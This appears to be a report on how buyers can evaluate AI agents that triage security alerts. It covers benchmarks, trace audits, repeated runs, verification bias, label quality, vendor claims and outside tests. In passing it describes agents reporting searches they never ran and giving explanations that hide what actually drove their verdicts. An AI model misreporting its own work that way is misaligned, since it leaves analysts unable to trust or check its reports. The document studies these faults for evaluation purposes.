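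| Version of AIDA | Attacks closed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The differences in missed attacks are too small to support a conclusion, but the challenge and the Judge do seem to usefully reduce false alarms. On the full set, the Strategist's verdicts would have escalated 43 harmless alerts, while AIDA escalated 12. At those rates, the hypothetical SOC would get about 120 needless escalations a day instead of 420.

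The Strategist caught many more attacks than ReAct did with the same model and tools, and its instructions are one likely reason. The instructions include warnings that an empty search does not make an alert harmless, and that for scans the alert's own contents may be the only sign of an attack. This advice is sound, and it also fits this test, where 223 of the 225 attack alerts come from scans. The Executor's tidier results may also have helped, but the experiments do not separate the two effects.

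The researchers ran AIDA, unchanged, on a second simulated company with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attacks and escalated two harmless alerts out of 317. This is encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval for its recall runs from 76% to 99%, the data come from the same family of testbeds, and there are no results for the other five approaches.

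Changing the model made a much bigger difference. On the 300 alerts, with the same instructions and procedure, recall was 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, 61% with GPT-OSS 120B, 76% with Llama 3.1 70B, 93% with Qwen3.5 9B and 100% with Gemma4 31B, which also escalated 31 harmless alerts. Extra rounds of investigation corrected seven of GPT-OSS's verdicts and made none wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and made 33 wrong. A buyer therefore learns little about a product's recall from hearing that it uses an adversarial multi-agent design.

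### Checks that a buyer can run on a trace

The trace findings are probably more useful to buyers than AIDA's score, because buyers can look for the same faults in any product that provides its traces. Much of this checking needs no labels or security expertise. The researchers counted empty searches with two programs that shared no code, and the results matched on all 6,235 traces.

**Did the query run?** A language model can describe a search that it never made, or one that failed. Jajodia and colleagues list invented answers among the causes of failure in SIABench's longer investigations, though not among the main causes for the two newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elastic tests its agents for invented tool results. A usable trace contains the exact query, the time range, and what the log system returned, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one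 that failed. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) records how many queries the agent planned in each run, how many ran without error, and how many returned anything. A buyer can also run the same query on the company's own log system and compare the results. If the vendor's software writes the trace, the buyer needs both this comparison and tamper-evident logs, which would reveal later changes, to treat the trace as evidence.

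**Does the result support the claim?** Liu and Wang gave language models simulated alerts, each with one of eight possible causes, and had them cite the observations behind their verdicts. When the models ran their own investigations in the ReAct style, 22% of the citations by a medium-sized model and 31% of those by a larger one were invalid. The same two models called 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action harmless. (Both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which is small and old by current standards.)

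Their remedy is a program outside the model that keeps a running probability for each possible cause. It accepts a verdict only if that cause has reached 80% and the model cites a current observation that made it more likely. The program records each prediction before the search that tests it, and an audit later replays the whole record to check the order of events, the citations and the stopping rule. With this program in control, none of 216 investigations ended with the wrong cause. The researchers warn that they designed the simulation themselves and that its searches return almost perfectly predictable results, unlike searches of real logs.

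Ordinary traces need only a simpler check. One of the agents that Eilertsen and colleagues tested wrote that a user called Daryl had 286 failed logins from the address 127.0.0.1. Anyone can check that number by counting the failures in the log. But 127.0.0.1 is the address a computer uses for itself, so even if the count is right, the entry does not identify where the logins began, and any explanation based on it needs more investigation.

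**Was the search wide enough?** AIDA's one miss in the second company involved a search that was too narrow. An intruder was requesting one web address after another, and the alert concerned one of those requests. The Strategist searched for that exact address, which occurred only once, so the search returned only the original alert. All three roles agreed to close the alert. A search for the requester would presumably have found the other requests. A count of empty searches would not have flagged this trace, because the search did return a record.

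Liu and Wang describe the opposite case, in recordings of a simulated intrusion. The alert reports a new scheduled task on a Windows computer. The task's name and folder match those of genuine Windows tasks, so someone who read only the alert would close it. A first search shows that a person's account created the task, whereas machine accounts created the 17 similar ones. A second shows that the person had logged in over the network from another computer. These searches were useful because a genuine task would have produced different results.

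For each common type of alert, a buyer's analyst can write down two or three questions that would distinguish an attack from its usual innocent explanation. A program can then check whether each trace for that type contains a search that answers them. When a search finds nothing, the buyer can rerun it on a machine or date where the activity is known to have occurred. If it still finds nothing, the fault is in the query or the log. Counting searches is not a substitute for these checks, because an agent can run useless searches and a vendor who knows the buyer is counting can easily add more.

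These checks find closures that the evidence in the trace does not justify, but they cannot establish whether a verdict is right. Most of the closures in ALERT-BENCH that had no evidence behind them were correct, and an agent can investigate well and still be fooled, as a careful analyst might have been by 3CX. Unjustified closures are still good candidates for a second look, and a buyer can track their share of all closures monthly without waiting for an attack.

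### Whether a repeat gives the same verdict

The last check is to run the agent again on the same alert. Language models generate text partly at random, and one different search early on can change the rest of an investigation. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully prevent this. Jajodia and colleagues did so and repeated each SIABench task three times with two models. The models still used different commands on similar questions, and their results varied more on harder tasks.

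*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, meaning that an agent always succeeds or always fails when it repeats a task, from trajectory consistency, meaning that it takes similar steps each time. A SOC cares most about outcome consistency, but an agent that takes different steps each time is harder to audit and may have reached the right answer by luck.

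Eilertsen and colleagues, at the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research establishment, had four models investigate the same alert 100 times. The alert's only text was "Suspicious behaviour". The models had half an hour of logs, which contained an attack on a web server. The researchers then repeated the test with half an hour of harmless logs. The models could answer malicious, benign or uncertain.

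| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Harmless logs: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

Two runs of Gemma on the attack would give the same verdict about 68% of the time (0.81² + 0.04² + 0.15²). If a test had included this attack once, Gemma would most likely have caught it, but in four runs out of 100 it would have closed the alert. GPT-5-mini's verdicts did not vary, but it never labelled the harmless logs harmless, so a SOC would have had to read every one of those alerts. The study tested small models on one attack and one quiet period, so it is more useful as evidence about the method than about any current product.

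Overall scores can hide this variation. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examines scanners that look for malicious add-ons for AI agents. Across three identical runs, the scanners' F1 scores mostly changed very little, yet on one dataset two of them changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the items. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs of a bug-finding agent reported 243 different bugs in total, but only 56 appeared in every run. These tasks differ from triage, but the same problem can occur there. If an agent misses a different ten attacks each time it runs on the same test set, its recall stays the same, but nobody can say which attacks it can catch.

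ALERT-BENCH ran each approach once per alert, so its results don't show how repeatable AIDA's verdicts are. One small hint comes from the experiment with other models, where AIDA with GPT-4.1 and AIDA with Qwen3.5 9B got the same totals on the 300 alerts but gave different verdicts on two of them.

Repeating investigations is cheap: at AIDA's price, ten runs on each of 200 alerts would cost about $220. By the rule for a run of successes, ten identical verdicts leave up to a 26% chance that the next one differs, and 59 bring it under 5%. A buyer might therefore repeat most alerts a few times and keep the long series for the kinds of attack that would do the most damage. The tester should rerun the whole investigation and not just the final decision, because much of the variation comes from the searches. The tester should also keep the answers separate instead of taking a vote, because if one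 run in five escalates an alert, an analyst will want to know what that run found. Self-Consistency took a majority of three runs and closed 54% of the attacks.

### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence

A language model can write a sensible explanation for either verdict, yet reviewers tend to rely on the plain-English explanation that most products provide, because it usually sounds sensible and is quicker to read than the trace. The Strategist and the Adversary wrote sensible explanations for opposite verdicts on Rebecca Blake's seven logins. A reader who had seen only the first might well have agreed that a script was at work, and the stated confidence of 0.95 would not have helped them judge whether that was true.

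An agent's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict. Researchers test this by asking a model the same question with and without a misleading hint in the prompt, then comparing the responses. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows the typical failure, in which the answer changes to match the hint while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions it. If the reasoning had led to the answer, the hint would have had to change the reasoning first. The hint evidently affected the answer more directly, without going through the written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments of this kind, along with work suggesting that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

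The same review also cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, as it may in a long investigation. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning, so a result from one setting is weak evidence about another. The tests with hints also used questions, not security alerts. Still, triage contains many natural hints, such as the case history that Elastic's agents read. An agent with such a history could close the alert on the accountant's login because 48 of the last 50 alerts were harmless, but give her familiar laptop as the reason.

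A tester can check for this with a method described in *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. The tester changes the evidence that was decisive according to the explanation, then checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For the accountant, the tester would edit the stored evidence so that the laptop is unknown, leave everything else alone, and run the agent again, perhaps ten times with each version because single verdicts vary. If the agent closes the alert just as often, the laptop was not decisive. The tester can then restore the laptop and change something the explanation left out, such as the record of 48 harmless alerts. If that changes the verdict, the explanation omitted evidence that mattered.

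The test needs some judgement, because an unchanged verdict is not always evidence against the agent. A booked holiday might be enough to justify closing the alert whichever laptop she used. Edits can also produce cases that would never occur. The product must be able to run on altered evidence, and a buyer may have to ask for that capability.

An explanation can pass a check for accuracy and still give a bad reason. An agent could accurately report that it closed an alert because it treated the 3CX app as safe based on its signature, even though the alert was about a real attack.

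## Why a deployed agent's own records can overstate its accuracy

After an agent has spent a few months in a SOC, its records contain thousands of verdicts on local alerts and notes on what the analysts did about them. These records are useful to a buyer as test data because the alerts are recent and come from the right organisation. However, the reference labels come from whatever checking the analysts happened to do, and the agent influences that checking by determining which alerts they open and often what they read before they decide.

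### Missed attacks that nobody records

The example SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attack-related. Its analysts review every alert that the agent escalates and none that it closes. The table compares two agents over 30 days, each with a specificity of 95%.

| | Agent with 95% recall | Agent with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related alerts escalated, of 300 | 285 | 180 |
| Attack-related alerts closed, of 300 | 15 | 120 |
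| Missed attacks in the SOC's records | 0 | 0 |
| Recall calculated from the records | 100% | 100% |

The analysts know only about attacks that the agent escalated, so both agents appear to have caught every attack. The records differ in the number of attacks found, but nobody knows how many occurred, and 180 could mean there were few attacks that month. Precision is the only rate that these records give correctly (1.9% and 1.2%), because it depends only on escalated alerts and the analysts checked all of them.

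Some missed attacks come to light later because their effects are noticeable, such as when ransomware locks the file server or a bank calls about a strange payment. But an intruder who quietly copies files for a year may never appear in the records.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, so they seldom learn which clear scans were wrong. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

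Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The scan looks abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the patients who have biopsies, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

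Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked patients in each group resemble the checked ones. Two-thirds of the checked abnormal scans were cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of the checked normal scans was cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The scan therefore found 67 of about 117 cancers, and its recall is 57%. In a SOC's terms:

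corrected recall = E × a / (E × a + C × b)

where E and C are the numbers of alerts escalated and closed, a is the share of checked escalations that proved attack-related, and b is the same share for checked closures. If nobody has checked any closures, b is zero divided by zero and there is nothing to correct with.

Checking a few closures may not help much either. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of two would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported 100% after correction. They calculate that one missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. Missed attacks are much rarer among closed alerts than missed cancers are in these examples. Even the worse agent has only 120 among about 285,000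 closures, so a random check of 1,000 closures would find none of them about two times in three.

The correction also requires that the decision to check depends only on the test result. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the available data cannot confirm this. If analysts reopen closed alerts that look odd, they will find more missed attacks than a random sample would contain, and the formula will understate the agent's accuracy. If they reopen the alerts that are quickest to check, the formula will probably overstate it.

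A SOC might instead count a closed alert as correct if no incident follows. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study that checked a test for broken elbows in a similar way. Patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray, while those with a negative result got a phone call a week or so later. The original researchers treated the X-rays and phone calls as equivalent. But 181 patients with negative results also had an X-ray, and de Groot and colleagues used these to estimate what X-rays for everyone would have found. The estimated share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% that the test needed to reach. An elbow that feels fine after ten days may still have a small fracture. In a SOC, the absence of an incident is even weaker evidence that closing the alert was correct, because intruders try to avoid detection.

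### Labels that depend on the agent's verdict

Having a person check every verdict before closure, as most AI users in Prophet Security's survey said they do, would seem to solve this. It works only if the reviewer would notice a wrong closure. Write r for the agent's true recall and c for the share of its wrongly closed attacks that reviewers catch. If the analysts confirm every real attack that the agent escalates, then:

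recall in the records = r / (r + (1 − r) × c)

An agent's recorded recall is higher when reviewers catch fewer of the attacks it missed. If reviewers of the 60% agent usually accept its closures and catch only one in ten of the 120 attacks among them, they find 12. The records then show 192 attacks, 180 of which the agent escalated, for a recall of 94%. More careful reviewers who caught half of the missed attacks would bring the figure down to 75%, which is closer to the true 60%.

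If an analyst reads the agent's verdict before forming an opinion, the analyst's label is not independent. The label is even weaker when an analyst can agree with one click but has to investigate to disagree. Elastic's 92% includes closures made with a one-click button. Such labels can also influence later verdicts. If an agent reads past cases, as Elastic's do, a wrong closure that an analyst accepted in a hurry becomes a precedent for closing similar alerts.

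An analyst who can't see the agent's verdict is still not fully independent of the agent if it selected the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers built while working inside a SOC. The companion gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, and the analyst makes the decision. An analyst who reads only what the companion gathered will tend to miss whatever it missed. Analysts also chose which tickets to use the companion on. Records from a tool like this cover only those tickets, and if analysts choose the routine ones, its agreement rate will be higher than it would be on the whole queue.

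Measuring how much analysts defer in practice would take an experiment. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines one with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners to test whether better-matched signals of an AI's confidence improve people's triage, but leaves it to future work. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), whose own evidence comes from interviews, propose another in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure with and without a language model.

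### What practitioners say about their own checking

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom worked in or ran a SOC and had used language models. Late in each interview, the researchers presented five risks: invented output, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance, where people depend on the model so much that they stop overseeing it properly. Participants in almost all the interviews rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

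Most participants insisted that people should verify a model's output before it takes effect, but a few admitted they do not always do so. Participants attributed over-reliance to tiredness, time pressure, inexperience, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. Some also felt that sharing a decision with a machine makes an analyst feel less responsible for it. One SOC manager expected over-reliance to develop gradually, with people skipping one review because the tool has been working well, then another, until the model is making the decisions even though nobody chose to let it.

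These are opinions and self-reports, so they cannot provide a value for c. The researchers chose the five risks and acknowledge that presenting them to participants may have made the risks seem more important. Admissions of not checking thoroughly deserve more weight, because people have more reason to exaggerate how thoroughly they check than to understate it. Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others expected models to help junior staff most. If both are right, the analysts who use an agent most will also be the ones whose labels are least independent of its output.

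### How often analysts are right without an agent

Independent analysts also make mistakes. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues, whose vulnerability-scanner case came up earlier, gave 12 analysts half an hour to review all six cases in their study, which involved 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in their own words. They had their usual tools and access rights but could not use AI or talk to each other.

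The 12 analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%, counting three blanks as wrong. On the two cases that the researchers classed as real attacks, they were right in 19 of 24, or 79%. In one of these cases, a computer inside the company tried to contact a server that attackers use to control infected machines. The company's defences blocked the connection, and three analysts called the case a false alarm.

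Only 39% of the analysts' explanations were correct. In a case about developers' network traffic, 11 analysts reached the right verdict, but only one explained it properly. Some of the others confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the weakest came from someone with more than ten years in IT. The labels can still be useful, since a good guess produces a correct label. Poor explanations are a bigger problem for an agent that learns from the reasons analysts write down when they close cases.

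The conditions were harder than ordinary work in some respects, because the analysts could not consult a colleague and most said they needed more time. Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts each judged ten alerts and together got 36 of 40 right. Neither study is large enough to give an error rate for analysts in general.

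Even the researchers' reference labels are inconsistent in one case, which involves routine Windows traffic that checks whether a computer is online. The paper's summary of cases lists it as a false positive, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine should never have sent that traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the twelve analysts were wrong to call it harmless. The share of correct decisions would then fall from 83% to 75% overall, and from 79% to 61% on real attacks.

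Label errors matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose analysts recognise all ten attacks among a day's 10,000 alerts but also mislabel 1% of the harmless alerts as attacks, so about 110 alerts are labelled as attacks. Measured against these labels, a perfect agent that escalated only the ten real attacks would have a recall of 9%, while an agent that repeated all the analysts' mistakes would have a recall of 100%.

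Unreliable labels can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Mistakes that analysts make independently of the agent usually lower its measured accuracy, but mistakes they share with the agent raise it. Shared mistakes are likely when the agent learned from the analysts' past decisions or when the analysts saw its verdict before making their own.

### Removing the cases that people dispute

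Discarding the cases on which reviewers disagree can make labels cleaner. AWS's *The state of AI for security* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud business did this for a benchmark that tests whether a language model can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. Several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. If they cannot settle a disagreement, AWS moves the sample to an unscored pool and never relabels it. AWS repeats the process until reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

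This has a clear advantage over the SOC's case records, because the reviewers judge independently and a mistaken objection can only remove a sample, never mislabel one. When people checked 100 scored samples at random, they found no wrong labels. (By the rule of three, up to 3% could still be wrong, which is about 290 of the 9,695 scored samples.)

Disputed samples are probably harder than average, so removing them may make the test easier. AWS excludes 5,127 of the 14,822 samples from the score, but its announcement doesn't give the number that were disputed. AWS also discards samples that models easily get right, which makes the test harder. None of the 12 models tested kept both false alarms and misses below 10%, so the benchmark is not easy overall. But its scores cover only code that reviewers could agree was safe or unsafe, and a security team also has to judge the rest.

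*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five approaches, which gave conflicting verdicts on 167 of the 225 attack-related alerts but on only 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If someone had treated the five as reviewers and dropped every alert on which they disagreed, the test would have lost 74% of its attacks and 14% of its harmless alerts. All five would then have had the same accuracy, 97%, because they agreed on every remaining alert. On the full test, they missed between 40% and 70% of attacks. Filtering by disagreement can therefore remove most of the attacks from a test and all of the differences between the agents' results. This is an extreme example, as the benchmark's designers did not filter their test this way and AWS's filter is presumably much milder.

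A SOC does something similar when it calculates an agent's agreement rate and leaves out cases marked "undetermined", as the 3CX alert would likely have been. Keeping these cases and reporting a range is safer. If an agent was right on 931 of 950 settled alerts and another 50 remain in dispute, its accuracy is 98% on the settled alerts and between 93.1% and 98.1% on all 1,000.

### Agreement with analysts and detection of attacks

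A buyer might object that the firm wants an agent that does what its own analysts would do, so their decisions are the right standard by definition. This objection has considerable merit. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* observed that local practice strongly shapes triage, and no outside expert can say whether a particular firm wants to hear about every blocked connection. Developers have also built on this idea for years. Wei and colleagues describe earlier systems that learned from analysts' past decisions, including AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones.

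However, a firm may not have a single standard to match. Chen and colleagues used analysts' decisions as the reference labels for REFINE, but they also cite interviews from 2019 that showed persistent disagreements between SOC managers and analysts. Thurner and colleagues, summarising the same interviews, describe a conflict between managers who focused on metrics and analysts who cared more about usable tools and practical limits.

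The larger problem is that agreeing with local practice is different from detecting attacks, and an agent can do one well and the other badly. Suppose a firm routinely closes alerts about blocked connections, like the one in Moosmann and colleagues' study, because the block worked. An agent that closes them too agrees with local practice every time. But the computer that tried to make the connection may still be infected, in which case both the agent and the firm have missed an attack. Agreement is the right measure for decisions that are the firm's to make, such as whether developers may use a certain tool, but not for whether an intruder is on the network, which doesn't depend on the firm's habits.

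Agreement with analysts also cannot show that an agent is better than they are. An agent that judged all six of Moosmann and colleagues' cases correctly would have matched only 60 of the analysts' 69 verdicts, or 87%. Each attack that it recognised and an analyst missed would have counted as an error. To credit the agent for those attacks, a tester needs labels from neither the agent nor the analysts. A seeded attack has such a label because the tester planted it.

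## Testing an agent before it is given authority

Planting attacks is the most direct way to measure recall, but it takes a lot of work, and a buyer can learn a good deal first from evidence that is easier to get. The table lists the evidence in order, from the furthest from the buyer's own SOC to the closest.

| Evidence | Whose alerts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's claim | The vendor's choice | That someone ran a test, if the vendor documents it |
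| Outside product test | A laboratory's | Which attack steps a product reports, under the same conditions as its competitors |
| Controlled study | Simulated | Whether analysts do better with the agent than without it |
| Trial on past alerts | The buyer's, from recent months | The agent's errors on local alerts, next to the analysts' |
| Shadow running | The buyer's, live | The same, with current data feeds and no hindsight |
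| Seeded attacks | The buyer's, live, with known answers | Recall for the kinds of attack planted |

### What the law requires of an accuracy claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, has brought cases against two companies over claims about the accuracy of their AI products. The claims were similar to those made for security agents, though neither company sold them.

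Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the complaint described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado had no competent and reliable evidence that the tool reached 98% across many types of text. The underlying model could classify only academic writing well, but Workado's users submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, the tool was right about 53% of the time. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes a further allegation that Workado had neither trained the model itself nor tested it on the kind of text its users typically submitted. The 98% figure may well have been true of scholarly abstracts, so the case shows how distribution shift can turn an accuracy claim into a legal problem.

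Under the order, Workado must have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well such a product works. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim. If security vendors had a similar duty, CrowdStrike's product page would presumably include the missing test date and number of attacks. But the order binds only Workado, and only for products that detect AI-made content. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects the standard of evidence for AI claims to require information about a model's training and testing, but notes that the standard is still developing.

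The other case, from November 2024, concerned Evolv, whose AI scanners look for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that Evolv lacked adequate support for claims that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and outperform metal detectors. The FTC gave more detail about failures in use than about the missing tests. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its test results and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

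Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The FTC acts only after customers have bought the product. A buyer can get earlier protection by writing the vendor's accuracy claim into the contract, for instance as a minimum recall the agent must reach in the buyer's own trial.

### Outside tests of security products

The best-known outside test is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. For each round, MITRE's staff choose real attacker groups and repeat their documented methods step by step on a test network. They record whether each vendor's product reported each step and how informative the report was. The 2025 round imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and moves through cloud accounts, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

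MITRE publishes counts and leaves scoring to others. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade press, counted only the most informative reports, and excluded any that a product made after a change of settings. By that count, three of the 11 products reported 89 or 90 of the 90 steps and raised no false alarms. The median product reported 33 steps, and the weakest reported ten. One product reported none of the 62 steps in the Scattered Spider scenario but 23 of the 28 in the other, so a buyer with mostly cloud systems would learn very little from its total.

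These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a detection product, but they do not measure a triage agent's recall. The test measures whether a product raises an alert, and the agent's work begins after that. MITRE also names the attackers months ahead and lets vendors change settings during the test, as long as it marks the change. A marketing manager at the vendor Exabeam calls the result "MITRE mode", meaning a configuration that nobody would run in practice. The test network is small and lacks the old systems and forgotten exceptions of a real company's network. Since 2024 MITRE has included some harmless activity to check for false alarms, but a few planted examples are not enough to measure specificity.

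Field Effect (2026), a vendor, advertises useful detections on 100% of the attack steps in its 2024 evaluation. The same press release includes MITRE's warning that results may not reflect performance in all production environments. SecurityWeek quotes a Forrester analyst who says vendors claiming 100% are probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition. This criticism seems too harsh on the three products that came within a step of a perfect count in 2025 without changing their settings, although their vendors also knew which attackers to expect.

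Fewer vendors now take part in MITRE's evaluations. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June of that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on product development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that his team may have made the test too hard and had let its planning forum with vendors lapse. Outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor withdrew because it feared a poor result or because it had better uses for its engineers.

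Poireault's article describes a possible alternative, a programme called PIVOT that the British testing company SE Labs announced in September 2026. Participants include CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom. Testers follow each attack from start to finish and separate products that stopped it from those that noticed it but let the attacker carry on. SE Labs will give the underlying evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before it publishes results in January 2027. That makes the results easier to check, though buyers would still be relying on two firms they do not control.

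AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing organisation, ran products through a 14-stage attack and watched how they behaved during harmless administrative work. It certified nine products. It does not name the ones that failed, so a buyer cannot tell whether an uncertified product failed or never entered.

None of these programmes scores an AI agent's decisions to close or escalate alerts. No independent test of commercial triage agents seems to have appeared by October 2026.

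In a 2026 press release about what it calls an independent study, Stellar Cyber reports that its triage agent analysed 138,475 alerts, closed 64% of them and escalated 15%. The text makes clear that the 15% is a share of alerts, although the heading above it reads "15% of True Positives escalated", which taken literally would be a recall of 15%. The percentages may not be shares of all the alerts, however. An automated news digest, ThreatCluster's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, gives 8,047 closures as the 64%, which implies about 12,600 decisions, or one for every 11 alerts. It also reports that the 99.7% in its title is agreement with analysts, and that the findings rest on reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials. Such a digest can contain errors, so a buyer should ask Stellar Cyber what happened to the other alerts before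 drawing conclusions.

### When the model has already seen the test

A public test can lose its value even if no vendor prepares for it. Language models learn from huge collections of text, and published test cases can end up in those collections along with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. The model may then reach the right verdict from memory, without needing to investigate. If an agent remembers the answers to a fraction m of the test and is right on a fraction a of the rest, then:

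measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × a

If an agent's model has already seen 30% of the alerts in a benchmark and answers all of those correctly, and it is 80% accurate on the rest, the agent scores 86%. A buyer whose alerts are all new to the model would get 80% accuracy.

Security tests are especially prone to contamination because defenders publish attacks in detail so that others can recognise them. These reports, which the agent may have seen in training, contain the file names, addresses and commands that a test built on the same attack would use. A tester can check for contamination by changing those details, keeping the events the same, and running the agent on both versions. If the agent does clearly worse on the altered version, part of its original score probably came from memory. The new details need to be chosen carefully, since an address that belongs to a well-known company, for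 example, could mislead the agent and lower its score even without contamination.

Most of a buyer's own alerts have never been public, so an agent is less likely to have been trained on them. That is a strong reason to use them for testing. But the vendor may have trained the agent on customers' data, so the buyer should ask whether it did.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study of analysts

A controlled study compares people who use a product with similar people who do not. In the largest one on AI triage products so far, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using Dropzone AI's agent finished investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy.

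The study took place in July and August 2025. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying security experience to use the agent or work manually. The manual group had two ordinary security tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and one about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. The researchers scored the answers against reference answers written by experts.

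| | Amazon cloud alert | Failed logins alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved with the agent | 45% | 61% |
| Gain in accuracy with the agent | 22% | 29% |

Random assignment is a strength of the study. If analysts had chosen for themselves, the keenest or most skilled might have picked the agent, and nobody could have told whether the savings came from the analysts or the agent. With 148 people, chance is also unlikely to explain savings of this size.

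However, the study used only two alerts. Testing more analysts gives a better estimate of how analysts in general would perform on those two, but not of how they would perform on an alert that suits the agent less well. According to the report, as quoted in Virtualization Review (2025), the study covered escalated alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". It therefore did not test the first decision to close or escalate, and cannot show how often the agent closes real attacks or escalates harmless activity. It also measured analysts who had the agent's help, and an agent that helps an analyst may still be unfit to work alone.

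"Accuracy" here is also a score for how closely an answer resembled the experts', not the share of verdicts that were correct. The announcement does not make clear whether 22% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the manual group had scored 60%, the agent's group would have scored about 73% with a relative gain and 82% with a gain in percentage points.

The announcement also reports that the manual group's reports became 27% less detailed over the study, while the other group's stayed as detailed or became slightly more so, and presents this as resistance to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the difference, but so could the fact that the agent drafts much of the text, since its drafts do not get shorter on the second alert of the day.

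The Cloud Security Alliance says that Dropzone AI supported the project as a corporate member without influence over its content, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI says that it commissioned the study. Both accounts can be true, and paid research can be honest. But a vendor that commissions a study has usually agreed to the question, and this question suited Dropzone AI's product.

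### What people remember between attempts

A much smaller study, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, used real alerts. Two of the researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university's SOC and handled eight tickets between them. They worked each ticket twice, once by hand and once with an agent they had built, and alternated which came first. They report that the agent saved about 40% of the time on average. The totals in their results come to 36%, and nearly all of the saving is in half of the tickets:

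| Order | By hand, average minutes | With the agent, average minutes | Saving |
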